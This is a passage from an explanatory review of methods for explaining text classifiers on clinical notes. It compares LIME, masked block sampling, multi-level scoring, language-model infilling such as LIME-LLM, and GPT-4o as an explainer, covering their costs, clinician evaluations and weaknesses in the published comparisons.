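In *The Next Generation of Medical Decision Support*, Bruckert, Finzel and Schmid (2020) propose deleting words by topic instead. They would use Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. On kidney-stone notes, one topic might contain "stent", "ureteral" and "cystoscopy". LIME would then perturb whole topics and score each one. Bruckert and colleagues argue that repeated runs would agree more closely and that the samples would be more realistic, because deleting words independently ignores how they occur together.

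Deleting a whole topic still leaves sentences with missing words, but it could remove interchangeable evidence together, which is its main advantage. If "dialysis", "ESRD" and "sevelamer" fall into one topic, that topic gets the credit that would have been split among the separate words. The same should hold for a discharge template, whose words always occur together and could well form their own topic. An auditor might then find a shortcut that word-by-word deletion misses because it splits the credit among too many words.

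Bruckert and colleagues ran no experiment, so nobody knows how well the topics would match the evidence a classifier uses. A good first test would be to plant a paragraph in the training notes. If the method works, one topic should receive most of the paragraph's effect, which LIME would otherwise divide among dozens of words.

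## Two other remedies: masking blocks and writing fluent replacements

Focused LIME reduces the damage to a note by limiting which words LIME may delete. Two other approaches can test every word. One masks whole phrases or sentences, only a few at a time, so most of the note stays intact in every copy. The other uses a language model to replace the missing words, so each copy still reads like ordinary text.

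### Masking a tenth of the note

Stremmel and colleagues developed the Masked Sampling Procedure for classifiers that read very long medical records. Their own classifier, a version of BigBird, accepts 32,768 tokens, so no part of an ordinary discharge summary falls outside its context window. The procedure works as follows:

1. Divide the note into consecutive blocks of ten tokens.
2. Mask each block with probability 0.1, independently of the others.
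3. Run the classifier and record how far the predicted probability falls below its value for the intact note.
4. Repeat 1,000 times.
5. Score each block by comparing the average fall in copies that lack it with the average fall in copies that keep it.
6. Compare the top blocks with randomly chosen ones, to estimate how often chance would produce so high a score.

The median summary in their MIMIC-III data has 1,430 tokens, or 143 blocks. An average masked copy loses about 14 blocks, and nearly every copy loses between 5% and 15% of the text. LIME's average copy, by contrast, loses half of the note's distinct words. The remaining text also stays readable under block masking, because the gaps fall in a few places instead of after every second word. Masking preserves the length of the note, so nothing shifts within the context window.

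The copies are still off-manifold, because clinical notes don't contain ten mask tokens in a row. But the classifier was at least exposed to mask tokens during pretraining, which hid 15% of the tokens in each text.

Blocks keep most short phrases together. If "no chest pain" takes three tokens, all three fall in the same block eight times out of ten, so the procedure removes the symptom along with its negation. The phrase can lose only its "no" when a block ends right after that word, and then it does so in 9% of copies. Averaged over all possible positions, this happens in about 1% of copies, compared with 8% for LIME. A long list of absent symptoms is more likely to be split across blocks, and masking the block that contains the "no" makes the remaining symptoms read as present.

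Block boundaries can fall in the middle of a sentence or even a word. For example, one block that a clinician judged informative reads "al likely improve as pna improves s p cabg complicated". It supports a code for previous bypass surgery, because "s p cabg" means "status post coronary artery bypass grafting". The procedure gives the whole block one score, so a reader has to find those three tokens among the ten.

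### A fixed number of queries

Each copy masks about a tenth of the blocks, so over 1,000 copies each block is masked about 100 times, whether the note has 50 blocks or 3,000. The number of queries needed therefore depends on the masking probability and the precision the user wants, not on the length of the note.

Stremmel and colleagues compared their procedure with Sampling and Occlusion, which masks one block at a time. For each block, it also repeatedly replaces the neighbouring words with a language model's suggestions, so that the score depends less on one particular context. The number of queries grows with the note's length. At 100 contexts per block, a 143-block summary needs about 14,300 queries.

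Over 20 discharge summaries, Sampling and Occlusion took an average of 17.81 hours per summary, while the Masked Sampling Procedure took 0.89 hours (53 minutes), making it 20 times faster. The paper's headline figure of "up to 100×" is for a version that masks half of the blocks in each copy and took 0.18 hours. Clinicians reviewed only the slower version in the main comparison. Fifty-three minutes is still far too long for a coder with a stack of summaries. It is also longer than the 45 minutes that Edin and colleagues needed for LIME and KernelSHAP together, though the hardware and classifiers differed.

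Running time also grows with note length, even if the number of queries is fixed, because each query takes longer. In Stremmel and colleagues' timings, one explanation took about 20 seconds for a 500-token document and more than six minutes for a 1,000-token one.

Precision also falls slightly as documents get longer. If the predictions vary by 0.1 for reasons unrelated to a given block, that block's score has a random error of about 0.01 after 1,000 copies. The highest score an irrelevant block gets by chance is then about 0.03 in a 143-block summary and about 0.04 in a chart that fills the context window, which is more than twenty times as long.

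### The clinicians' verdict on the blocks

In the main test, Stremmel and colleagues ran their procedure on 20 summaries and Sampling and Occlusion on another 20, then kept the top five blocks for each diagnosis or procedure code. Two clinicians each received 400 blocks from each method and 400 random ones. Without knowing where each block came from, they marked whether it was informative for making the diagnosis.

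| Blocks from | Informative, reviewer 1 | Informative, reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Masked Sampling Procedure | 72 of 400 | 75 of 400 |
| Sampling and Occlusion | 41 of 400 | 45 of 400 |
| random choice | 7 of 400 | 10 of 400 |

The reviewers agreed on 96% of the blocks, so the result doesn't depend on one person's judgment. But it does depend on which notes each method received, because some summaries state their diagnoses more plainly than others. The significance test also treated the 400 blocks as independent, even though they came from only 20 notes. Running both methods on the same summaries would have kept differences between notes from affecting the comparison, with little extra work.

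More than 80% of the procedure's top blocks were uninformative, but the design limited how well any method could do. If a note contains only one informative block for a code, four of the top five must be uninformative. The two teams of MDACE coders marked 1.2 and 3.4 passages per code, which implies that the maximum share of informative blocks in the top five is somewhere between 24% and 68%. The procedure's share was about 18%, so it may have found most of the available evidence or only a quarter of it.

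Some of the informative blocks named the diagnosis outright, and masking one that contained "pneumonia" lowered the probability of the pneumonia code by 0.41. Others used an abbreviation, such as "nstemi" for a type of heart attack. Another mentioned amiodarone, a drug that doctors mostly give for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Masking that block lowered the probability of atrial fibrillation by 0.19. Like acyclovir for shingles, amiodarone is only indirect evidence of the diagnosis, so an auditor would want to follow up on it.

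The review measured plausibility. It also didn't include LIME, so there is no direct evidence that block masking does better than LIME on hospital notes.

### Does lighter masking help?

A smaller trial comes closer to testing whether damaged text causes poor explanations. Before the blind review, Stremmel and colleagues varied the masking probability while keeping the classifier and the block size the same. One clinician then judged 117 blocks for each setting.

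| Share of blocks masked | Informative blocks | Copies of each note |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 10,000 |
| 30% | 23% | about 3,300 |
| 50% | 22% | 2,000 |
| 90% | 9% | about 1,100 |
| random choice | 5% | none |

Heavier masking found less medical evidence, as critics of LIME would predict. The difference between 10% and 90% masking is too large to be chance. The difference between 10% and 50% is more relevant to LIME, but with 117 blocks per setting, it could easily be chance.

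The trial also varied more than the amount of masking. Stremmel and colleagues fixed the number of times each block was missing at 1,000, so heavier masking came with fewer copies. At 90%, each block was present in only about 110 copies, so the chance error in its score was about three times as large as at 10%. Each setting also used a different random sample of summaries. Repeating the trial with the same notes and the same number of copies at every masking level would be easy and very useful.

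### Evidence in several blocks

Light masking changes how a method scores evidence. Suppose a prediction depends on several pieces of evidence, each in its own block. If all of them are necessary, masking one block changes the prediction whenever the others are kept, which is the case in most copies at a masking probability of 0.1. If any one is enough, masking a block changes the prediction only when all the others are masked too, which is rare. The table compares the resulting scores with LIME's scores for single words at its default weights.

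| Pieces of evidence | All required, LIME | All required, blocks | Any one suffices, LIME | Any one suffices, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |

Block masking is much better for evidence that works only in combination, but much worse for evidence that a note repeats. In the earlier example, a note conveys kidney failure in five interchangeable ways. The chance that even one of 1,000 masked versions of the note lacks all five blocks is about 1 in 100, so block masking would almost always score every sign of kidney failure at zero. It has the same trouble with exact repetition, unlike LIME's default setting, because it hides one "dialysis" and leaves the copied sentence two pages later.

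Hospital notes are so repetitive that this could explain many of the uninformative blocks in the review. When the real evidence scores close to zero, irrelevant blocks fill the top five by chance. But if repetition were the main cause, masking 50% of the blocks should have found more evidence than masking 10%, and in the small trial it didn't.

Scoring pairs of blocks helps when a note contains two interchangeable pieces of evidence. Masking both removes the evidence completely, so the pair scores 1 even though each block scores only 0.10. The procedure needs 10,000 copies for each pair to be missing from about 100 of them, again regardless of the note's length. Stremmel and colleagues estimate that Sampling and Occlusion would need 100 million queries to do the same for a 1,000-token note, but they count tokens instead of blocks. Dividing the note into separate blocks of ten tokens gives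 4,950 pairs, which would need about half a million queries, still 50 times as many as the masking procedure.

They ran the pair version on 15 summaries and looked for pairs whose joint score exceeded the sum of the two separate scores. The blocks in these pairs were a median of 490 tokens apart. Stremmel and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier integrates information from distant parts of a note. Repetition could equally explain it. If a diagnosis appears in both the account of the hospital stay and the discharge list, masking one mention has little effect because the classifier can still use the other, while masking both removes the information.

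### From sentences down to words

Ten-token blocks are a compromise between sentences, which are easy to score but vague, and words, which are precise but numerous. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes MExGen, a framework that uses more than one size. MExGen first scores whole sentences. It then splits only the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words, keeps the others whole, and scores the text again.

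Suppose a note has 100 sentences of 15 words each. C-LIME, MExGen's version of LIME, draws perhaps ten copies of the note for every unit it scores, so the first pass, which scores sentences, would take 1,000 queries. Splitting three sentences into words leaves 97 sentences and 45 words, so the second pass would take 1,420. The two passes would take 2,420 queries in total, compared with 15,000 for scoring all 1,500 words from the start at the same ratio.

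C-LIME also removes at most a few units from each copy. In a note of 100 sentences, ordinary LIME might delete half, while C-LIME with a cap of three would leave at least 97.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the cap on deletions fairly directly. They gave ordinary LIME the same sentences and phrases as C-LIME and at least as many queries, and used both to explain a small language model's summaries of news articles. They then removed the text each method ranked highest and measured how much less likely the original summary became. Removing C-LIME's choices lowered the likelihood clearly more. This is better evidence for limiting deletions than the comparison in *TT-XAI*, where the list of permitted words changed at the same time.

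The test still somewhat favours light deletion, because it starts by removing a few units and removes at most about a fifth of the text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that a rival method did better at larger removals in some tests because it had perturbed larger parts of the text. The simplest method, which removes each unit once on its own, came close to C-LIME throughout. When a language model answered questions about short passages, for example, the area under the curve was 56.4 for C-LIME, 54.9 for single removals and 38.5 for a SHAP method that groups neighbouring tokens. (Larger is better, because the curve plots the fall in the output.) Most of the gain may therefore come from leaving the text nearly intact, and little from the regression.

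None of these experiments used a clinical note or a classifier. The approach should be easy to apply to a classifier, since a predicted probability is simpler to work with than a generated summary. Splitting notes into sentences would be harder. MExGen uses a general-purpose language parser that relies on punctuation and verbs, so it may parse a medication table as one very long sentence.

Repetition is again the main risk. If five sentences each convey kidney failure, removing up to three of them doesn't change the model's output. All five then score zero in the first pass, so MExGen never splits them into words. A single-level method at least gives every word a score, however small.

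### Filling the gaps with a language model

The other remedy allows large changes to the text but aims to keep it fluent. An early version used BERT to guess the missing words. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) tested a method that replaces one word at a time with each of BERT's ten most likely guesses and averages the effect on the classifier. The paper found no evidence that this was better than deleting the word.

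One reason is that deleting a single word does little damage. The other, more serious reason is that the replacement can be the same word that was deleted. In "a group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT guesses the missing word "hot" with a probability of 0.9997, so the replacement is nearly always "hot", the prediction doesn't change, and the word scores about zero. It scored about zero even after Pham and colleagues randomized the weights of the classifier's final layer, so the score had nothing to do with the classifier.

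Clinical notes are full of predictable words. A language model will easily restore "kidney" in "chronic ___ disease", the missing half of a sentence the doctor copied from earlier in the same note, or the standard wording of discharge instructions. If the classifier relies on a template, the infilled copies will still contain nearly the same template, and an auditor will not find the shortcut.

LIME removes many words at once, so it leaves more gaps to fill. When Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill the gaps in LIME's copies, the explanations improved on tests that remove the top-ranked words from the training data, train a new classifier and check how much accuracy it loses. They did not improve on tests that compare the scores with words that people had marked. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tried filling gaps with BERT and saw no measurable benefit over deletion.

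*Double Trouble* gives another reason to be cautious about deletion curves. On film reviews, when the test deleted words, simple deletion got a better (smaller) area under the curve than BERT replacement, 0.424 against 0.473. When the test replaced words with BERT's guesses, BERT replacement did better, with 0.492 against 0.507 for deletion. Each method beat the other on the test that altered the text the same way it did. Anyone comparing LIME with a fluent alternative has to report both tests or use one that favours neither.

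### LIME-LLM and LLiMe

Mihaila and colleagues use a large language model for the same job. Their method, LIME-LLM, starts like LIME by choosing which words to mask. The language model then fills the gaps and must leave every other word unchanged. Each mask produces one new text, and the remaining steps are much the same as in LIME.

It uses only 20 texts per explanation. In half of them, the language model makes replacements that should preserve the classifier's original prediction. For a negative film review, it might change "plot" to "story". In the other half, it makes replacements that should reverse the prediction, such as changing "terrible" to "great". The instructions forbid synonyms in this second half because language models tend to replace "terrible" with "poor", which doesn't change the prediction.

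*LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model more freedom. The model writes new sentences similar to the original, using words the original didn't contain, until the collection covers every class the classifier can predict. This explores more of the classifier's behaviour and can suggest edits that would change a prediction. But a free paraphrase may change vocabulary, sentence structure and tone together, and Mihaila and colleagues object that a linear model then can't separate their effects. Keeping the unmasked words fixed avoids much of this problem.

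The LIME scores given earlier come from their comparison on three sets of short texts, which also covered the other methods. Each score is the chance that a word people marked as important ranks above one they didn't mark, so 0.5 is no better than random.

| Method | Film reviews | Toxic posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP (grouped words) | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
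| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM came first on all three datasets, ahead even of Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the model's internals. Mihaila and colleagues put its lead over LIME at 34% to 135%, but the lead looks so large partly because LIME did worse than chance on two of the datasets. On ungrammatical sentences, LIME-LLM was only about 0.1 above chance.

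Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's scores to broken text, arguing that deleting a slur makes a post nonsensical. But deleting a slur should usually make a post look less toxic, which would lead LIME to give the slur a high score. SHAP also queries the classifier on texts with words missing, yet its scores stayed above 0.5 on all three datasets.

A mix-up over which class LIME was explaining would fit the numbers better. LIME's software explains class 1 by default. In the usual numbering of these datasets, class 1 is "positive" for reviews, "normal" for posts and "acceptable" for sentences. Every post in the test was hateful or offensive and every sentence was unacceptable, so LIME would have given the decisive words negative scores and ranked them last. Half of the reviews were positive, so their errors would roughly have cancelled out. This would produce two scores well below 0.5 and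 one close to it, as in the table.

The paper says it used LIME's default settings but not which class it explained, so this is only a guess. If it is right, reversing LIME's ranking for the ungrammatical sentences would raise LIME's score from 0.255 to 0.745, well above LIME-LLM's. Rerunning the baseline with the predicted class specified would show within minutes whether the guess is right.

Even a sound comparison would measure only plausibility, and LIME-LLM has an advantage on such a test. Its language model can identify which words make a review negative, and the method uses this both to favour likely important words for masking and to choose replacements that reverse the label. According to the paper's appendix, a language model also drafted the marked words in both the reviews and the ungrammatical sentences, and people then checked them.

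The score also depends on which language model writes the replacements, although a faithful explanation should depend on the classifier and not on that choice. On film reviews, with the same classifier, the score was 0.681 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.682 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.578 with GPT-4.1.

Mihaila and colleagues say they have not explored longer inputs. Twenty texts are too few to determine scores for 600 words. At ten copies per word, a note would need 6,000 rewrites, and if each reproduced a 2,000-token summary in full, the language model would write 12 million tokens to explain one prediction. LIME-LLM used about 1,800 tokens to explain each short text. Masking sentences instead of words and asking only for the missing text would require far fewer tokens, so token use alone doesn't rule out the approach for notes.

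### A replaced finding makes a different patient

Meaning is a harder problem than cost. Swapping "terrible" for "great" turns one film review into another believable film review. A clinical note describes one patient from several angles, and its parts depend on each other. Take this invented example:

"CT showed hydronephrosis from a ureteral stone. Creatinine 1.8. Urology placed a stent. Discharged with the stent in place."

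Suppose a classifier gives the note a 0.80 probability of a long stay, and LIME-LLM masks "hydronephrosis from a ureteral stone". The probabilities below are invented too.

| Text after "CT showed" | Probability of a long stay | Fall from 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| "a swollen kidney and a stone in the ureter" | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| "no abnormality" | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| "an abscess beside the kidney" | 0.90 | −0.10 |

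Depending on the replacement, the finding seems to matter a lot, a little or not at all, or even to count against a long stay. Unlike deletion, which only removes the phrase, infilling tests the classifier on a patient with a different scan result, and many different results are possible. Averaging over the language model's suggestions doesn't solve this problem. If the model proposed the three replacements with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the average fall would be 0.04, largely because the most likely replacement restates the finding.

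The third version also contradicts the rest of the note, since a patient with a normal scan would have no reason to receive a stent. The note as a whole is as unlike a real record as many of LIME's fragments are, but a person skimming the samples is less likely to notice because every sentence is grammatical. Real notes do contain contradictions, often from copied text, so a classifier's training data may include a few. Notes in which a normal scan is followed by treatment for an obstructed kidney will be rare in that data.

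The language model can avoid the contradiction in two ways. It can infer the obstruction from the stent and write the finding back in, so the phrase scores zero. Or it can rewrite the later sentences to suit the new finding, as LLiMe's free paraphrasing would allow. The note is then consistent, but the scan, the creatinine and the stent have all changed together, and nobody can tell which change affected the prediction. When the details of a note depend on each other this much, it isn't possible to change the finding, keep the other words fixed and keep the note consistent all at once.

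The instructions to preserve or reverse the prediction also become harder to follow. Most people know which words would turn a bad review into a good one. To turn a predicted long stay into a short one, the language model would have to guess what this classifier responds to. It might write "uncomplicated recovery" when the classifier relies on a template. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) found that even on ordinary text, language models wrote natural-sounding edits that often failed to change the classifier's output. Older methods with access to the classifier's internals were better at changing it.

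Infilling suits some parts of a note much better than others. Replacing underscores with invented names, as in the earlier check for shortcuts, leaves the patient's condition unchanged, and so does replacing "Your" with "The" in the discharge instructions. Replacing vital signs and laboratory values is riskier because the new values have to agree with the diagnosis and with each other.

### Handing the whole explanation to GPT-4o

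In LIME-LLM, the language model writes text and a regression calculates the scores. Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, asked GPT-4o to explain a BERT-type classifier that judges whether a medical study's methods are rigorous. GPT-4o chose which tokens to mask, received the classifier's outputs and then scored every token itself, but it wrote no replacement text.

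It collected plenty of information, first masking each token on its own and then testing another 10 to 30 combinations in each of ten rounds, chosen based on earlier results. Zhou and colleagues compared its scores with those of Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP that groups tokens, using 200 texts of about 400 tokens each. They masked the top-ranked tokens step by step and averaged the change in the prediction, so a higher figure is better.

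| Method | Average change in prediction |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.225 |
| SHAP (grouped tokens) | 0.222 |
| GPT-4o, given the tokens | 0.029 |
| GPT-4o, given only their positions | 0.025 |

Letting GPT-4o read the words made almost no difference. Its scores barely correlated with those of the other methods (0.032 at most), while SHAP and Integrated Gradients had a correlation of 0.367 with each other. GPT-4o scored "pilot" as a sign of rigour, although the other two methods and the human criteria treat a pilot study as less rigorous. Each explanation cost about a dollar.

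More masking would probably not have helped, since SHAP needed only 86 masked copies for a 512-token text. GPT-4o already had the effect of masking each token separately, and copying those numbers would have produced a usable explanation. It seems to have failed to keep track of hundreds of numbered tokens and their results, a task better suited to a regression. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap when they asked language models to rank the parts of a text that had most influenced the summaries the models wrote. On one set of news articles, C-LIME scored 12.7 and DeepSeek-V3's own ranking scored 10.5.

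Zhou and colleagues used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and one set of instructions, so their result is a poor guide to what current models can do. A current model given the same task could write a short program to fit the regression, and the method would then differ from LIME mainly in its choice of masks.
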